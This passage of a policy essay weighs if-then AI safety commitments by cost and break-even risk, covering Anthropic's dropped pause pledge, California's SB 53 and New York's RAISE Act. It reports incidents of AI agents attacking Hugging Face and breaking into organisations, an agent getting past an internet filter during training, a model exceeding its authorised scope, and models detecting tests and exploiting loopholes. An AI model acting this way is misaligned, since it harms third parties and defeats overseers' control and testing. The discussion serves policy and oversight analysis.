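A skeptic who puts p at 0.2 percent would support only whistleblower protection. At 2 percent she would support everything down to audits, and at 3 percent she would add the research programme. The figure for the pause allows for the 6 million lives that a general AI could have saved during the one-year delay, valued at $1 million each, or $6 trillion in total.

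Cheaper measures don't always have lower break-even probabilities. If the research removed 5 percent of the risk, its break-even probability would be about 0.5 percent, lower than testing's. Some measures may also pay for themselves without general AI. If incident reporting helped companies prevent $500 million in losses from hacking by today's AI agents, it would be worth its cost even if p were zero.

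Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, looks for common ground of this kind in his Pluralistic essay *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He doesn't think AI is intelligent or that present techniques will make it so. He wrote the essay in April after a public discussion in Montreal with Bengio, who had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to act. Doctorow thought this sounded like Pascal's wager, and wondered how anyone would know they had lost the bet. By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion pursuing superhuman AI. If another $2 trillion or $3 trillion doesn't produce it, he expects believers to ask for more.

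That money has mostly paid for building AI rather than for protecting people from it, so his complaint applies better to investors than to Bengio. But it is fair to ask when preparation should end. An if-then commitment makes the question less urgent, because people can wait indefinitely for a capability without putting the costly safeguard in place.

Bengio's organisation LawZero wants to develop AI as an open and auditable "digital public good". Doctorow wants the same for ordinary software, because American companies could remotely disable another country's tractors, phones and office programs. He proposes that he and Bengio's side build this software together first. If superhuman AI still looks like a threat afterwards, he promises to help mobilise the people who built the software.

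A country might defend itself better against a hostile AI if its engineers could inspect the software that runs its hospitals and power stations. The proposal would do much less to stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. Openness could make that danger worse, because publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards. A safer point of agreement for Bengio and Doctorow would be to let independent experts inspect AI models rather than to publish the weights.

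### Keeping a commitment under competition

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an influential early set of if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

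Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

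Karnofsky had expected this kind of pressure. In his Carnegie Endowment essay he wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival without similar safeguards were close to building a better model. Anthropic's executive also had a point about r. If a less careful rival would reach the same capability a month later, one company's pause might remove very little of the risk and would cost that company a great deal.

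People can also get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes that companies act as though they had written their commitments in 2020. One trigger might then have been an AI that appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour, and the post argues that models have since done this or come close. It proposes that companies pause, because nobody knows which safeguards are needed. But triggers are easy to choose after seeing what models have done, and whether an AI "looks" deceptive is too vague a test to bind anyone. Still, a written threshold lets people see when a company has moved it.

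Both companies did pause some of their work in 2026, mainly because of incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

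On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

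Most if-then commitments depend on a model's capabilities, but these pauses mostly followed from things models had done. Such an incident is often harder to dispute than a test score, so a commitment could use both as triggers. For example, a company could promise that if an agent escapes its sandbox, training will stop until engineers find out how. But relying on incidents alone would be dangerous, because the first one might be the catastrophe the commitment was meant to prevent.

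### What triggers duties under state laws

A law can bind every competitor at once. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed at developers of the most powerful models. GovAI notes that company policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for the California and New York laws.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below extinction. It also protects whistleblowers.

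Other duties apply only after an incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. An escape that led only to hacking would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

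SB 53 does not name a capability at which development must stop. A large company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

SB 53's computing threshold takes effect before anyone has found a danger, so the law is only partly an if-then rule. That hardly matters to a skeptic, because complying costs little. The companies with the heaviest duties can afford the paperwork, and Casper and colleagues point out that most of the leading ones had already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list, such as assessing risks.

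### Missed capabilities and late triggers

Testing has become harder as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, or exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers may also fail to get the best performance out of a model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around it. If a dangerous capability depended on that software in the same way, a tester with a weaker version might miss it.

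Suppose the tests in the licensing example miss general AI 40 percent of the time. The break-even probability then rises only from 0.04 to 0.07 percent, so a skeptic should still support licensing with a trigger. But someone who puts p above about 18 percent should now prefer to require licences immediately, because the expected harm from missed cases exceeds what the trigger saves. Karnofsky accepts that people who think the danger is huge and imminent may never find if-then commitments cautious enough.

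A late trigger can do more harm to the skeptic's side of the bargain. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in about seven months, and a government could easily need longer to recruit inspectors and write licensing rules. Some safeguards must be ready even earlier. If a company improves its security only after testing a finished model, a thief may already have copied the weights.

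If licensing came late and removed only 0.3 percent of the risk instead of 3 percent, the break-even probability would rise from 0.04 to 2.2 percent. Suppose the government could avoid the delay by spending another $20 billion in advance to train inspectors, secure computers and draft the rules, so that only issuing the licences had to wait for the trigger. The break-even probability would then be about 0.2 percent. A skeptic who puts p at 1 percent should support this $25 billion plan and reject the $5 billion one, because its licensing would come too late to do much good.
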